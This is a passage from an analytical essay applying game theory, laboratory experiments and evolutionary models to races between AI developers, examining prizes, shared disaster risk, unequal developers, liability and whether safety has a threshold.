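In long races the dilemma is reversed, and safe behaviour spreads even where unsafe behaviour would earn the developers more. Suppose unsafe work is never detected. Two safe developers each earn 2 per round and spend 1 on safety, while two unsafe ones each keep the full 2 with probability 1 − p, so the pair does better with safety only if p is above 0.5. Yet players who start safe and then copy their rival prevail from p = 0.25 upwards. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking when p is between 0.25 and 0.5.

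Part of the gap arises because the payoffs assign no risk of disaster to a mirroring player who meets an unsafe rival, even though that player is itself unsafe from the second round on. If it bore the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 0.5. A smaller gap remains when unsafe work is sometimes detected, because a safe developer then takes the whole market for that round. At a 30% chance of detection, unconditional safety prevails above about 0.34, but the developers as a group benefit from it only above about 0.45.

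### Five racers and shared disasters

More competitors make short races worse. A safe developer gets its share of the prize, 1/N, only if all the others are safe too. Unsafe developers leave every safe one behind and split the prize among themselves. Weighing all possible numbers of unsafe rivals equally, as the two-player comparison did, safety spreads only if

1/N > (1 − p)s(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

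With five developers the sum in brackets is about 2.28, and at a speed of 1.5 the disaster probability has to exceed 0.94. A risk of 0.9 is therefore enough to keep two developers acting safely, but not five. The lower limit stays at 0.33 regardless of the number of developers. The advice to prefer small groups still holds here, but for a new reason. Each additional developer makes it more likely that someone acts unsafely and takes the prize.

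Han and colleagues also modelled disasters that spread, so that when an unsafe developer fails, its safe rivals lose some or all of their earnings too. This changes nothing in short races, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has no prize and almost no income left to lose. In long races it makes unsafe behaviour more common, because being careful protects a developer less when it can still lose earnings through a rival's failure.

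A shared disaster makes players more careful in the collective-risk dilemma but not in the race model, because the racers stake only their winnings. They own nothing beforehand that a disaster could take away, and no number of careful developers can make the race safe for everyone. The climate model includes the endowment and threshold that the race model lacks, but it has no prize. A model of five developers with a market to win and a great deal to lose needs all three features.

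### Adding a prize to the example

Suppose again that there are five developers, each with an endowment of 1, that contributing costs 0.1, and that three contributors are needed. This time the free-riders split a prize W equally, and a disaster destroys the prize along with everything else. If exactly three developers contribute, each of them is pivotal.

- If it stays, the group is safe and it has 0.9.
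- If it leaves, only two contributors remain. Three free-riders now share the prize, so it has 1 + W/3 if no disaster comes and nothing if one does. Its expected payoff is (1 − r)(1 + W/3).

It leaves if the second amount is larger:

(1 − r)(1 + W/3) > 1 − c

W > 3(r − c)/(1 − r)

At a risk of 0.9, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.8/0.1 = 24, so the prize has to be worth 24 times everything the developer already has. At a risk of 0.3, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.2/0.7, or about 0.86, so a prize worth less than what the developer already has is enough.

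| Risk (r) | Prize above which a pivotal contributor leaves | Prize above which contributors would rather have all five race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 24 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 267 | 445 |

Between the two limits in each row, the developers are in a trap. Free-riding is each developer's best reply to anything the others do, so all five free-ride, even though all five would be better off with three contributors. Above the higher limit, those three contributors would be better off if everyone raced. At a risk of 0.9 and a prize of 50, each would rather race with the other four and face a 90% chance of ruin than do safety work while two rivals collect 25 each. This assumes that a developer values a 10% chance of 11 more than a certain 0.9. A developer more averse to ruin than these averages imply would need a larger prize before it preferred to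 race.

A prize makes the size of the risk matter again. Without one, a pivotal developer contributes whether it puts the chance of disaster at 30% or 90%. When there is a prize, raising that estimate from 30% to 90% multiplies the largest prize the developer can resist by 28. The climate modellers' advice to make the danger felt is therefore more useful for calculating developers in a race than for those with nothing to win. This sensitivity to risk also means that a single optimist can end cooperation. If the prize is 5 and two contributors put the risk at 90% while the third puts it at 30%, the third stops contributing, which leaves the other two no reason to continue.

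### When less than 24 is enough

The limit of 24 holds only for three contributors who know that they are the three. If the developers cannot agree on roles and each contributes with the same probability, a free-rider collects the prize both when it brings the danger back and when three or more of the others happen to contribute. Adding this gain to the earlier condition for indifference and checking every probability shows that a prize of about 2 rules out any equilibrium of this kind at a risk of 0.9, and a prize of about 0.04 does so at a risk of 0.3. The same two figures apply to imitators in a large population. At the higher risk, agreement on who contributes therefore lets the group withstand a prize roughly twelve times as large.

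Reaching that agreement also becomes harder. With a prize of 10, the two developers that stay out do better than the contributors by 5.1 instead of 0.1, so all five have a strong reason to want to be one of those two.

As the prize grows, spare contributors drop out first. When each contributor's work had a 5% chance of failing and there was no prize, a fourth developer gained only a net 0.016 by joining. A prize of 0.04 removes this incentive, because joining means giving up half the prize, or 0.02.

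The limit also falls if the winner expects to keep its prize even if it loses its endowment. Leaving is then worth (1 − r) + W/3, so at a risk of 0.9 a prize of 2.4 is enough to make leaving worthwhile. An executive who expects to have sold their shares before the disaster, or a government that believes a military lead would outlast it, is closer to this case than to the first.

Han, Leibo and colleagues suggest that the risk is often individual. If each developer's carelessness endangers only itself, its own safety work always decides its fate, and with no prize all five contribute, two more than under a shared risk. The first to break away would have the prize to itself and expect (1 − r)(1 + W), which exceeds 0.9 once W is above 8. A second breaks away once W is above 16, and all five race only above 40. Individual risk thus gives more safety when prizes are small, and safety declines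 gradually as the prize grows, rather than suddenly as it does under a shared threshold.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem?

A common defence of racing is that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay that disputes this view, points out that the argument has the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, though both sides would prefer that neither raced. The main alternative is the stag hunt, a coordination problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only together. Each will wait for the stag if confident that the other will too, and otherwise will chase a hare alone.

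The right policy depends on which of the two games applies. In a stag hunt, each side will hold back if it is assured that the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race even if it were certain that the other would not, so preventing a race requires changing the payoffs. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) places AI races among the hard cases, where individual and collective interests diverge, rather than among coordination problems such as agreeing on common platforms.

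In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They start from the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Under those assumptions, they argue, a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the systems and the undermining of liberal democracy. A state that cares about survival should then prefer to hold back if it can trust its rival to do the same, which makes the race a "trust dilemma".

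Askell and colleagues use "collective action problem" to cover both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, though they are sometimes read as taking the same side. Their definition requires only that each party gains by defecting given what it expects the others to do, whereas the older definition they adapt requires that it gains whatever the others do. They note that the stag hunt is easier to solve, because any change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt.

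A model from RAND, an American research organisation, contains both games and shows where one turns into the other (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country wins the race. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Acceleration by either country causes both the same loss, L.

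Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is a quarter. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | If the shared loss is 1 | If the shared loss is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a loss of 1, accelerating is better against either choice by the rival, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a loss of 3, a country does best to match its rival, so it is a coordination game. The switch comes where the loss equals the expected gain from accelerating alone:

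G = (½ − x) × (value of first place − value of second place)

Here G is 2. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if G is larger than L, and a coordination problem if it is smaller.

The two readings therefore differ over one payoff, what a developer gets by racing while the others hold back. There is a dilemma if it expects to do better that way than by holding back too. Those who stress the prize treat that payoff as large, while Katzke and Futerman treat it as small because they count war and loss of control among the racer's own losses.

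The model also shows how much trust a coordination game requires, which relates to the first of Askell and colleagues' conditions for cooperation. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is the better choice when q is above G/L. With a loss of 3, the country needs to be two-thirds sure. As the prize grows, the required confidence rises to certainty, and with a still larger prize no amount of trust is enough. The two games therefore differ partly in degree, since a coordination problem that requires 95% confidence is not much easier than a dilemma.

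The prize is more tempting in RAND's version than in the running example, because a disaster subtracts a fixed sum and never takes away the prize. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post that mostly defends the prisoner's dilemma reading, treats this assumption as the weak point in its argument. If racing makes a developer more likely to lose control of what it builds, the prize for racing alone shrinks and the game becomes more like a stag hunt.

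In RAND's model, neither country can free-ride in a safe outcome, because both have to hold back. When three contributors out of five are enough and the prize is below the limit, the developers have to coordinate and also compete over who gets to stay out. That competition is a game of chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. Abraham and colleagues dismiss this game as unrealistic for their two countries, but it is part of the problem for five developers from the start.

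### Is there a prize, and who gets it?

All of this assumes that being first is an advantage, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. A company that enters a market second can free-ride on the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to settle, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Askell and colleagues present their own analysis as a pessimistic case in which the leader has at least a moderate advantage. They add that AI development may be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finishing line. If such a race is close, developers still benefit from speed, but a leader with a comfortable margin has less reason to sacrifice safety for it.

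A race without a finish line resembles the long races of the 2019 model, in which regular income matters more than the prize. Abraham and colleagues find something similar in a model where countries choose again in every round until general AI arrives. If arrival in any one round is unlikely, the returns along the way matter more than the prize. Cooperation can then last if both countries earn more at the baseline pace than when both accelerate, and if each would respond to a defection by accelerating permanently. If they expect arrival soon, the prize matters more. Forecasts of imminent breakthroughs can therefore weaken cooperation even if they are wrong.

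Belief in the prize can have the same effect. *To Regulate or Not*, the journal version of the race model, cites the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that situations people believe to be real have real consequences. A developer that expects the winner to take everything will race even if there is no such prize.

Han and colleagues (2026) do not think AI development has to be winner-takes-all. Open and proprietary models already exist side by side, with different specialities and prices. Companies could also build shared safety tests or adopt the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary profits from AI more widely. Han and colleagues leave open when such sharing would reduce competitive pressure.

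The running example gives a partial answer. Suppose the five developers pool a fraction of the prize and divide it equally, whoever wins, while the free-riders keep the rest. If they pool everything, a contributor has 0.9 + W/5 as long as the group is safe, and leaving would put its own share at risk, so a larger prize becomes a reason to stay. At a risk of 0.9, sharing about 16% of the prize is enough to keep a pivotal contributor in place, however large the prize is. At a risk of 0.3, the developers would have to share about 80%, and they would have to believe that the winner will pay.

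## Unequal developers and people outside the game

The analysis so far assumes that the five developers are identical and that nobody else has anything to lose. Real developers differ in how much they can add to safety or danger, how much of a disaster's harm they would bear, and how far ahead they are. Most of the people a disaster would hurt do not develop AI. These four inequalities have different effects, some of which counteract each other.

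### What each developer can contribute

Suppose the safety work of developer A counts for 4, B's for 3, C's for 2, and D's and E's for 1 each. The weights might represent shares of the computing power used at the frontier. The group needs a total of 8 out of 11.

It can therefore do without 3 units, and a developer can block success alone only if its weight is more than 3. A can, because the other four reach only 7. B cannot, because the others reach exactly 8 without it, provided that all four contribute. There are now four groups in which every contributor is pivotal, compared with ten when the developers were equal:

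| Contributors | Total weight | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 | D, E |
| A, B, D | 8 | C, E |
| A, B, E | 8 | C, D |
| A, C, D, E | 8 | B |

A belongs to all four groups, B to three, and C, D and E to two each. C is twice the size of D but has no more influence. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which a given developer brings the total up to the threshold. A's index is one half, although it has only 36% of the weight. B's is one quarter, and C, D and E have one twelfth each.

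If developers can't compensate one another, A's power to block success gives it little influence over who contributes. B can hope to stay out while the other four do the work, but A can't, because the group fails without A and A loses along with everyone else. The others know this, so they can leave A to contribute and argue among themselves about who joins it.

Suppose the developers can pay one another or make other concessions, each contributor gives up 0.1, and the risk is 0.9. B and C each gain 0.8 from a success they contribute to, and D and E each gain 0.9 from it without contributing, so A could in principle demand up to 3.4 for its cooperation. But A would lose 0.8 by carrying out its threat to refuse, so the others have reason to doubt the threat and reject the demand. They have less reason if A would suffer little in a disaster or expects a large prize for racing.

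The largest developer may also have the highest safety costs. Suppose safety work costs 0.1 per unit of weight, while each developer still has 1 to lose. A would then pay 0.4, and at a risk of 0.3 it would refuse even when pivotal, making success impossible. A transfer could solve this. If C, D and E contribute and B does not, B can pay A slightly more than 0.1 to take part and still gain nearly 0.2.

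A higher threshold gives smaller developers the power to block success too. B gains it at a threshold of 9, C at 10, and D and E at 11. The highest threshold may be the realistic one for some dangers, because a company that can do little for safety may still do a lot of harm. For example, if a small developer can publish a dangerous model for anyone to download, four larger developers' care won't make up for it.

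### What each developer stands to lose

The basic game assumes that a developer bears the whole of its loss of 1. Suppose instead that it bears only a share s, and that the rest falls on lenders, insurers, the state or the public. A pivotal developer then has 1 − c if it contributes and 1 − rs on average if it does not, so it contributes when

r × s > c

With a cost of 0.1 and a risk of 0.9, a developer has reason to contribute only if s, the fraction of the loss it would bear, is above 0.11. At a risk of 0.3, s must be above 0.33. At least three of the five equal developers have to meet this condition, because two contributions achieve nothing. If three of them would bear less than a third of the loss at the lower risk, the two that would bear all of it have no reason to contribute either.

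Limited liability keeps s down, because shareholders cannot lose more than they have invested. If a disaster does $500 billion of damage, a company worth $100 billion can lose at most a fifth of that. A fifth is enough to make it contribute at a risk of 0.9 but not at 0.3. Low exposure also makes racing more tempting. If a developer would lose only half of what it has, including any prize, then at a risk of 0.9 the prize needed to tempt a pivotal contributor to leave falls from 24 to about 1.9.

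The gap is wider for harm to people outside the game. Suppose a disaster costs the five developers 1 each and the public 95, and three contributions costing 0.3 in total would prevent it. The answer to whether the work is worth paying for depends on who pays and whose losses they count:

| Who decides | Cost | Loss it counts | Acts if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pivotal developer | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
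| All five merged into one company | 0.3 | 5 | 6% |
| A government that counts a fifth of all losses | 0.3 | 20 | 1.5% |
| Someone who counts everyone's losses | 0.3 | 100 | 0.3% |

Merging the developers into one company removes every cooperation problem between them but lowers the cutoff only from 10% to 6%. At any risk between 0.3% and 6%, that company would still do too little. The number of developers therefore matters less here than whose losses they take into account. No developer's choice would change if the public stood to lose 9,500 instead of 95. Liability can make a company count more of the harm, but only up to the value of what it owns.

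A catastrophe that killed everyone would be different, because a limit on financial losses would not save executives and employees. The gap is widest for disasters that cost more than a company is worth but leave the people who run it unharmed.

Simulations suggest that unequal exposure also makes cooperation harder among the players themselves. In *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022) simulated 200 players who learned by repeating choices that had worked out well. The players met in groups of six, and a group reached its target if at least half its members contributed a tenth of their endowment. Half of the population faced a higher risk than average and half a lower one, and a disaster took 70% of a player's remaining wealth. As the gap between the two risks widened, high-risk players contributed more, but not enough to offset the drop among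 low-risk players, and fewer groups reached the target.

Merhej and colleagues point out that players behave in the same way whether their risks really differ or they only believe they do. The condition above has the same property, since it depends on r and s only through their product. A developer that doubts the danger and one that would escape most of the damage are equally hard to persuade, but evidence about the danger could win over only the first.

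### Rich and poor players in the laboratory

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) adapted the €40 game for 240 students in groups of six. The target was again €120, and a group that missed it had a 50% chance of losing its remaining money. A computer made the payments in the first three of the ten rounds. In the equal version, every player paid €2 in each of these rounds. In the unequal version, three players paid €4 a round and three paid nothing, which left the "poor" with €28 and the "rich" with €40. Players in some groups could also announce how much they planned to give, but the announcements weren't binding.

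Each version had ten groups. The number that reached the target was:

| | Equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| No announcements | 5 | 2 |
| Announcements allowed | 7 | 6 |

The drop from five to two is weak evidence that inequality does harm. If inequality made no difference, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The rise from two to six when unequal players could announce their plans is somewhat stronger evidence that announcements help, though it comes from only twenty groups.

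In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich made up for the head start, and both rich and poor players ended up paying about €20. In those that failed, the rich paid an average of €12.83 and the poor €18.17, including the payments made by the computer. The groups already differed in the fourth round, the first in which players chose for themselves. Rich players gave €3.17 in that round in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that later failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that the poor will not make up for inaction by the rich.

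Their payoffs may explain why. If every player gave €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, the rich would keep €26 and the poor €14, compared with an expected €20 and €14 if nobody gave anything more. Equal payments from then on therefore brought the poor no expected benefit.

Poor players did pay more than their share in an experiment where they had more to gain. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave players between €20 and €60 and set the risk at 90%. All 26 unequal groups reached the target, with the poorest players giving about 71% of their money and the richest about 47%. A player who gave 71% of €20 kept nearly €6, instead of an expected €2 if nobody contributed. All 24 equal groups also succeeded, so the experiment can't show whether inequality makes success less likely. In another experiment, *When Fairness Is Not Enough*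 also found that richer players were reluctant to give and that groups depended on poorer players giving more than they thought fair.

In all of the experiments, the players best able to pay often held back. Whether others filled the gap varied, plausibly because those others stood to gain different amounts. Cooperation may suffer most when the richest players are also the safest. In an earlier experiment that the 2018 study reviews, cooperation fell when players differed in both endowment and risk, because the rich gave less when they were less at risk. The AI company with the most money for safety work may also be the one most likely to survive a disaster.

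### Rich and poor players in evolutionary models

Evolutionary models can follow inequality over much longer periods. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* models 40 rich countries and 160 poor ones, with each rich country having four times the endowment of a poor one. Contributors give a tenth of their endowment, and a group of six needs the equivalent of three average contributions. One rich and one poor contributor are enough, but it takes five poor contributors if no rich country contributes. This is a weighted threshold like the one for developers A to E.

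The model also lets risk fall as more groups succeed. In the long run, about 83% of rich countries and 78% of poor ones contribute, and 84% of groups succeed. Success depends largely on how quickly rich countries' sense of risk fades as more groups succeed. Changing that rate for poor countries makes little difference.

The outcome also depends on who copies whom. If countries copy only others of their own class, the rich still contribute but only about a quarter of the poor do. If a tenth of the poor countries are then made to contribute unconditionally, the number of poor contributors rises from about 40 to about 135. In *Homophily and wealth inequality shape mitigation behavior in coupled social-climate models* (2025), however, copying within a class can prevent an environmental collapse when conditions are already bad and the poor countries have the means to behave differently from the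 rich.

The policy lessons about copying require many rich and many poor players, so they don't apply to five developers. The weighted threshold doesn't depend on copying, so it still applies.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, studied a different inequality, in how many rivals each developer has. They ran the race model, with its safe and unsafe developers, on networks of 1,000 players who had about four links on average. A few players, called hubs, had far more. Each player raced against all its neighbours, added up its winnings, and sometimes copied a neighbour who had earned more.

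Unsafe behaviour became less common in short races when some developers had many more connections than others, including in races where developers would all be better off acting safely but tend not to. It hardly changed on a grid where everyone had the same number of neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers always act safely, starting with the best connected. In long races, fixing the behaviour of the best-connected developer alone was enough to make safe behaviour prevail in most runs. They suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few influential developers, and even that more inequality between developers might ease the race.

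The benefit nearly disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each player's winnings by its number of links. Hubs influence others partly because they take part in more races and so earn more in total. Five frontier developers that all compete with one another have four rivals each, so there is no hub. They are closer to the well-mixed population, in which permanently safe players had very little effect on the others. A chip supplier or cloud provider is more like a hub, but its influence comes from being able to refuse sales, not from others copying it.

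### Leaders and laggards

Most models of an AI race assume that the developers start in equal positions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a symmetric race between two players as the standard assumption and lists it among its limitations. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead models a frontrunner and a laggard, each choosing between a moratorium and a race. In its model, a lead is worth more when the technology is more predictable, and with no uncertainty even the smallest lead guarantees victory.

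The effect of a lead is easiest to see in the RAND model, where first place was worth 10 and second place 2. Suppose now that the leader wins 80% of the time if both hold back or both accelerate. It wins 95% of the time if it accelerates alone and 50% if only the laggard accelerates. Any acceleration costs both sides 2. The expected payoffs are:

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 8.4 | 3.6 |
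| Only the leader accelerates | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| Only the laggard accelerates | 4 | 4 |
| Both accelerate | 6.4 | 1.6 |

The leader would rather hold back if the laggard does. But whether or not the leader holds back, the laggard does better by accelerating, and the leader then has to accelerate too. Each ends up 2 worse off than if both had held back. The leader holds back when the shared loss is above 1.2, but the laggard does so only above 2.4, because it has more to gain from accelerating.

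If the leader can see the laggard accelerate and respond in time, the laggard can expect 1.6 instead of 4 and should prefer to hold back. Secrecy weakens this deterrent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms agree to slow down, but rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a system. The longer progress stays hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds, and the more attractive breaking the agreement becomes.

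Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they responded to what their opponent had just done. These two influences are hard to tell apart, because a participant falls behind only if the opponent has chosen the unsafe option more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game, in which a safe round gives one step of progress and an unsafe round gives one and a half. After the fifth round, the race has a 20% chance of ending at each turn. A player one step behind a rival who keeps choosing the safe option needs two unsafe rounds to draw level, and the race may end first, so waiting lowers the player's chance of catching up.

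The leader among real developers can change quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each held first place at some point in 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on votes between anonymous answers. Companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run them, can also be close behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the model R1 was built to match.

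Frequent changes of leader make an agreement easier in one respect. A developer that expects to be ahead half the time averages a payoff of 6 if both sides always hold back and 4 if both always accelerate. It therefore has a reason to accept a rule that binds the laggard, even if it is the laggard today. This reason disappears if developers expect the next lead to be decisive.

Differences in revenue affect how much developers have to lose as well as how strong they are. In 2024, Google's parent Alphabet took in about $350 billion, mostly from advertising, while OpenAI took in roughly a hundredth of that. AI revenue has grown very quickly since then, but a company with a large business outside AI can survive coming second, and it has more to lose if it is held liable for a disaster. A company that depends on investors' belief in its next model has less to lose and more reason to hurry.

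### Can one developer pay for everyone?

Inequality can also help. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a group may get a shared benefit if one member gains enough from it to pay the whole cost. Suppose developer A could do all 8 units of safety work itself at a cost of 0.1 each. At a risk of 0.9, it would do so even if nobody else contributed, because it would spend 0.8 to avoid an expected loss of 0.9. If it had four times as much to lose, it would do the work at any risk above 0.2. Everyone would be safe, although the other developers would contribute nothing.

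This works only for safety measures that one developer can provide for others, such as research, tests and tools that rivals are willing to adopt, and not for restraint. A leader can publish a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, but delaying its own system can't stop a rival from releasing a dangerous one. A leader that slows down alone also gives up the lead that allowed it to slow down, which helps to explain why Anthropic's rule on pausing depends on how far ahead the company is.

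Governments can restrain companies that are beyond a leading developer's control. China requires security assessments for many generative AI services offered to its public, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Each government also considers losses that companies ignore, so it has reason to act on smaller risks. But neither can regulate the other's developers directly, and each considers mainly the losses to its own citizens. The export controls show that a government can use its power to protect a lead as well as to reduce a shared danger, and they give a country that is behind another reason to accelerate.

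## A sharp threshold or a risk that changes by degrees

In the basic game, the third contribution removes the entire 90% risk. This sharp threshold turns a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, in which three developers will contribute if each trusts the other two to do the same.

The jump in risk at the threshold may also be the least realistic part of the game. If every contribution lowered the risk a little, no developer would be pivotal, and each would have to decide whether a small reduction justified contributing.

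### The marginal-risk rule

Let R(k) be the probability of disaster when k developers contribute. A developer that sees k others contributing can expect 1 − R(k) if it free-rides and 1 − R(k + 1) − c if it joins them. Joining is better if

R(k) − R(k + 1) > c

So a developer should contribute if doing so lowers the probability of loss by more than c. The pivotal condition, r > c, is the special case in which one contribution removes all the risk.

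The table applies the rule to three kinds of risk. In the first, three contributors remove a risk of 0.9. In the second, the same risk falls by 0.18 with each contributor. In the third, each careless developer independently has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

| Contributors among the other four | Reduction with a threshold of three | Reduction with an even decline | Reduction with independent accidents |
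|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The entries in each column add up to the total reduction in risk from five contributions, which is 0.9 in the first two columns and 0.83 in the third. A threshold puts the whole reduction in one row, where it far exceeds the cost, while an even decline spreads it over all five rows and may not exceed the cost in any of them.

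### Does AI safety have a threshold?

A disaster either happens or it doesn't, but its probability can still change smoothly. If one company improves its security, the chance that someone steals a dangerous model might fall from 5% to 4% without crossing any threshold.

Physical systems can have tipping points. An ice sheet that has warmed past a certain temperature may go on melting even if the warming stops. AI may have a tipping point too, for instance if danger rises steeply once a system can improve itself without human help. But that tipping point would be a level of capability, whereas the threshold M is a number of contributors. If any one developer can cross the tipping point and ruin everybody, all five have to hold back, and M is 5. A threshold of three makes sense only if three careful developers can neutralise the danger from two careless ones, perhaps with defences strong enough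 to contain whatever those two release.

People can also set thresholds themselves, such as the capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards in developers' safety frameworks. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) concerns the automation of AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Nobody claims that the danger jumps at exactly double speed. According to the policy's change log, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

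Anthropic hoped that its thresholds would prompt joint action. If a model reached one, the company would adopt the safeguards itself and use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that this had mostly failed because the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

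The line for automated research has caused similar trouble. Also in February, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on judgements more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic has also revised its thresholds several times since 2024. These revisions may improve the policy, but they make it harder for a rival to treat the line as fixed.

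One company's policy is narrow evidence, but the difficulty it describes is general. Unless someone finds a natural threshold, it is safer to study how cooperation fares when risk changes by degrees.

### When risk falls evenly

Suppose risk starts at 0.9, each contributor lowers it by 0.18, and contributing costs 0.1. Contributing is then each developer's best choice whatever the others do, so all five contribute, the risk disappears, and each keeps 0.9. The developers don't need to trust one another or agree on who does the work, so in this case they are better off without a threshold.

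At a cost of 0.25, contributing is never worthwhile for an individual developer. A contribution lowers the risk by 0.18 for each of the five developers, a total benefit of 0.9, but the contributor weighs only its own 0.18 against the cost. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which all five free-ride and expect 0.1 each, although each would have 0.75 if they all contributed. With a threshold of three, a developer whose contribution meets the threshold would still gain 0.65 after subtracting the same cost.

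Whether a player gains by contributing depends on the number of players. If a hundred players share the same total risk, each contribution lowers it by only 0.009. At a cost of 0.1 nobody contributes, and everyone expects 0.1 instead of 0.9. A player gains by contributing if c is less than 0.9/N, so at this cost cooperation is in each developer's own interest in groups of up to eight. Being few therefore helps developers who choose their best reply, even without random groups or imitation. Five developers that copied whoever earned more would still drift towards free-riding, because a free-rider in a single group is always 0.1 ahead of a contributor.

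With an even decline in risk, each developer has little to lose by leaving. In the threshold game, a prize for racing had to exceed 24 before a pivotal contributor left at a risk of 0.9. With an even decline, the first of five contributors leaves once the prize is above about 0.10, because leaving raises the risk by only 0.18 and the developer gets the whole prize. The others follow one at a time, at prizes of about 0.25, 0.52, 1.14 and 4. Limited liability is also a bigger problem. At a contribution cost of 0.1, a developer contributes only if it bears more than 56% of its loss, compared with 11% for a pivotal developer in the threshold game.

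### When one careless developer is enough

The even decline assumes that a fixed amount of danger is divided among the developers. For some dangers, a more natural assumption is that each careless developer adds its own, because it might lose control of its system or let someone steal it. If each careless developer has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is 0.7 with one careless developer, 0.7² with two, and so on.

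A developer that becomes careful removes its own 30%, but this makes a difference only if nobody else causes the disaster anyway. With m other careless developers, the chance that they all get through safely is 0.7^m, so contributing lowers the risk by

0.3 × 0.7^m

Before subtracting its cost, being careful raises a developer's expected payoff by 0.3 when everyone else is careful, 0.103 when three others are careless and 0.072 when four are. At a cost of 0.1, being careful is therefore worthwhile if at most three others are careless. If all five developers are careful, each has 0.9 and would lose by becoming careless. If all five are careless, the risk is 83% and each expects about 0.17, but none would gain by becoming careful alone. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the developers face a coordination problem even though the risk has no threshold.

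The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the pure form of this structure in 1983. He distinguished public goods by how individual efforts combine. Efforts usually add up, but under the weakest-link rule the group gets only the smallest one. For example, if each family on a low island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the 1983 paper, repeats the formula for this rule, X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what everyone gets.

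People have little reason to free-ride under this rule, because anyone who does less than the others reduces their own benefit. Since doing more than the others is a waste, each person matches the rest, up to the most they want to give. When people want different amounts, the one who wants least sets the level for all, and Hirshleifer notes that the efficient level is generally somewhat higher.

The example with five developers is a softer version of a threshold game. If a careless developer were certain to cause a disaster, all five would have to be careful to prevent one. With a 30% chance each, partial care still helps, but the last developer to become careful reduces the risk most.

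The opposite of the weakest link is the best shot, in which the group's outcome depends only on the largest single effort. Safety research that everyone can copy is close to this. Free-riding should be worst in this case. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments with the most free-riding under the best shot and the least under the weakest link. So the same companies may have good reason to secure their own models and still leave shared research to one another.

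### Starting from carelessness

If just one of five careless developers commits to safety, the others will follow. The first loses 0.028 initially, because it spends 0.1 to lower the risk by 0.072. Each of the others then has only three careless rivals, so a second gains slightly by joining, a third gains more, and the rest follow. But the margin is thin, and at a cost of 0.11, two developers would have to start together.

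More developers make the safe outcome harder to reach, though no less stable once they have reached it:

| Developers | Risk if all are careless | Careful developers needed before the rest follow | Confidence needed in each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 97% | 6 | 62% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 96 | 96% |

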